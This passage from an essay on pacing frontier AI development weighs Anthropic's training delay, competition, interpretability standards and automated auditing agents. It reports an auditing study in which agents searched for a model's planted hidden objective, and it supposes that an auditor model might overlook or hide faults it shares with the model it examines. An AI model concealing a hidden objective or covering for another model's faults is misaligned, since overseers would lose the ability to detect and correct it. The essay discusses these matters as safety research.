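In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. Embedded evaluators and laws would answer part of this objection, as long as the companies don't choose the evaluators or write the laws.

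### What Anthropic's delay buys

Anthropic has taken some steps alone. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. A commenter there adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

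According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's model suggests that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's other research continues, and researchers can apply what they have learned in the meantime when pretraining starts.

The wait before using new models could have a larger effect, because it applies again with each model and slows the process by which AI improves AI:

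| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Amodei proposes the longer wait for legislation. These figures are medians with wide uncertainty, from a model whose recent forecasts were badly off. But only enormous errors would change how they compare with the gap in the forecasts. Three days is less than 0.3% of three years, and even two months is under 6%.

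It would be unfair to judge Anthropic's training delay only by whether it gave interpretability time to mature, since that was not its main purpose. Six weeks may be enough to fix particular security weaknesses. The delay also shows that a leading company can voluntarily postpone a training run, although rivals may not follow.

### Competition

Many people who accept the danger still doubt that one company should stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) repeats Anthropic's statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. If the next company is less careful, the pause could make things worse.

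In his November essay, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead over China. He wants an extra year or two, but American companies cannot get two years from a lead that is rarely longer than one, even if they all slow down together. They would also need export controls that lengthen the lead or an agreement that slows China as well. Two extra years would still close only two thirds of a three-year gap and a quarter of an eight-year one.

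Lifland concludes that a domestic slowdown is not enough, and that making the risk very low probably requires an international agreement. Amodei also mentions such agreements but relies on them much less.

The competitive argument can also speed up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices, because a company that races to the front encourages its rivals to race as well. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively. If every company reasons that stopping would hand the lead to someone else, each may be right about its own decision, and all of them may still move faster than they want to.

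### Waiting for what?

A second reason not to wait is that nobody has defined how much understanding would be enough. Pachocki has come closest to proposing a rule. As Kaplan describes it, companies would share limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

Loss is at least a number, but Kaplan argues that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz adds that differences in tokenisation and training data make it hard to compare losses between companies. These are problems with measuring capability, which people know how to do fairly well, and the milestones for understanding have more serious ones.

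If a rule required explanations that pass the strictest tests Gao has in mind, companies might have to stop for decades, because every existing method scores zero on those tests. If it required only that they run some interpretability tools and report the results, Anthropic could meet it already. A useful standard would have to fall between these and concern the dangerous behaviour. One possibility is a minimum detection rate for planted faults. Companies could start with a low rate and raise it for more capable models, but someone would still have to judge how much risk is acceptable to choose the numbers.

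Lifland would rather avoid such a standard for now. He favours limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could check without deciding how well anyone understands a model. He supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature.

The missing standard makes a conditional pause hard to administer, but it is a weaker reason for continuing, because companies also have no agreed standard for when it is safe to proceed. Whether people see the lack of a standard as a reason to stop or to continue will depend on whether they place the burden of proof on developers or on regulators.

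### Letting AI do the interpreting

The third argument against waiting is that researchers will need stronger models to understand models. Anthropic found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and a person labelling one per minute would need 250 years of full-time work to finish. Anthropic had an AI system do the labelling instead. AI has since become much better at such tasks, as the neuron descriptions by Goodfire's agents show, although some of the improvement comes from better tools and from studying different models.

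Labelling is well suited to automation because a computer can check the label. Working out what is wrong with a model is a harder test for an agent. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent based on Claude a model with a hidden objective, the same model that human teams had investigated. The agent's tools included a sparse autoencoder. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. When a second agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

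This shows why running more agents is not enough. If ten agents each have an independent 13% chance of being right, at least one will be right about 75% of the time, but somebody still has to recognise a correct answer among the ten. Researchers running a trial can do so because they know what they planted. In a real audit nobody has that knowledge, and a persuasive wrong answer could be worse than none. Today's agents are far more capable than those of 2025 and would probably do better, but METR and Redwood still found their agents often unreliable when they investigated the Hugging Face incident.

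A stronger model also has more opportunity to mislead. If the auditor shares the faults of the model it examines, it might overlook or hide them. Lifland and colleagues don't want a superhuman AI researcher to take charge of building its successor, because they think companies are not on track to align one. Companies could reduce this risk by using an older model they trust more, or by having several different models check one another, though models trained in similar ways may share blind spots.

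Even AI systems that could be trusted to do research would not automatically close the gap. Suppose interpretability needs another five years of work at the present pace, and AI makes that work ten times faster, so that it takes six months. If AI also makes capabilities research ten times faster, models will go through five years' worth of progress in those six months and end up just as far ahead of anyone's understanding as they would have been without the speedup. Automation helps only if it speeds up interpretability more than capabilities, or if companies deliberately use more of it on interpretability.

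Waiting periods could do that. Under Amodei's proposal, a company may not use a much stronger model to improve the capabilities of future models during the wait, but as he describes the rule, the company could still use it for interpretability. If a new model arrived every six weeks and the wait was 90 days, capabilities researchers would always be working with a model at least two generations older than the one their colleagues in safety could use. The claim that AI must do the interpreting is therefore a good reason to give interpretability researchers the best available models. It supports building stronger models only if the current ones can't do the job, and nobody has shown that they can't.

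### Does interpretability speed up AI?

Interpretability could also widen the gap if what researchers learn helps companies build more capable models. There is at least one clear example, involving state-space models. These are an alternative to transformers that can process long texts with less computation, but they used to be worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) tested them on small artificial tasks, including one based on induction heads, and found that they had trouble recalling earlier tokens and comparing tokens with one another. Fu and colleagues designed a new layer to correct this, and a model using it came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity on a standard collection of web text.

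The analysis of how transformers track word order, which helped make very long inputs possible, is another example. Venhoff and Arcuschin's experiment with a base model and a reasoning model is a smaller one, since knowing why a model isn't using a skill gives people a better idea of how to get more out of the model.

There are at least as many counterexamples. Google DeepMind's months of work on better sparse autoencoders did little to show what they were useful for, and the readable models that Gao and his colleagues trained need far more computing power than ordinary ones. Sometimes changes meant to improve a model also make it easier to read, as Cammarata found with image models.

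The rival explanations for the recent acceleration are reinforcement learning, a backlog of pretraining research and AI that helps with engineering. None of them depends on anyone having understood a circuit, which also suggests that interpretability has had a small effect so far. Potts's examples show that this could change, and AI agents that do both interpretability and capabilities research might turn a finding about a model's weaknesses into a better model within days.

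The indirect effects may be larger. Amodei notes that some high-stakes businesses avoid AI because nobody can set limits on its errors. If interpretability reassures them, AI companies will have more customers and more money for scaling. Pachocki's proposal would link understanding to scaling more directly, since each milestone in understanding would allow companies to build a more capable model. Faster interpretability is supposed to mean faster scaling under this rule, so a milestone that companies could reach without being able to detect dangerous behaviour would be worse than one that took a long time to reach.
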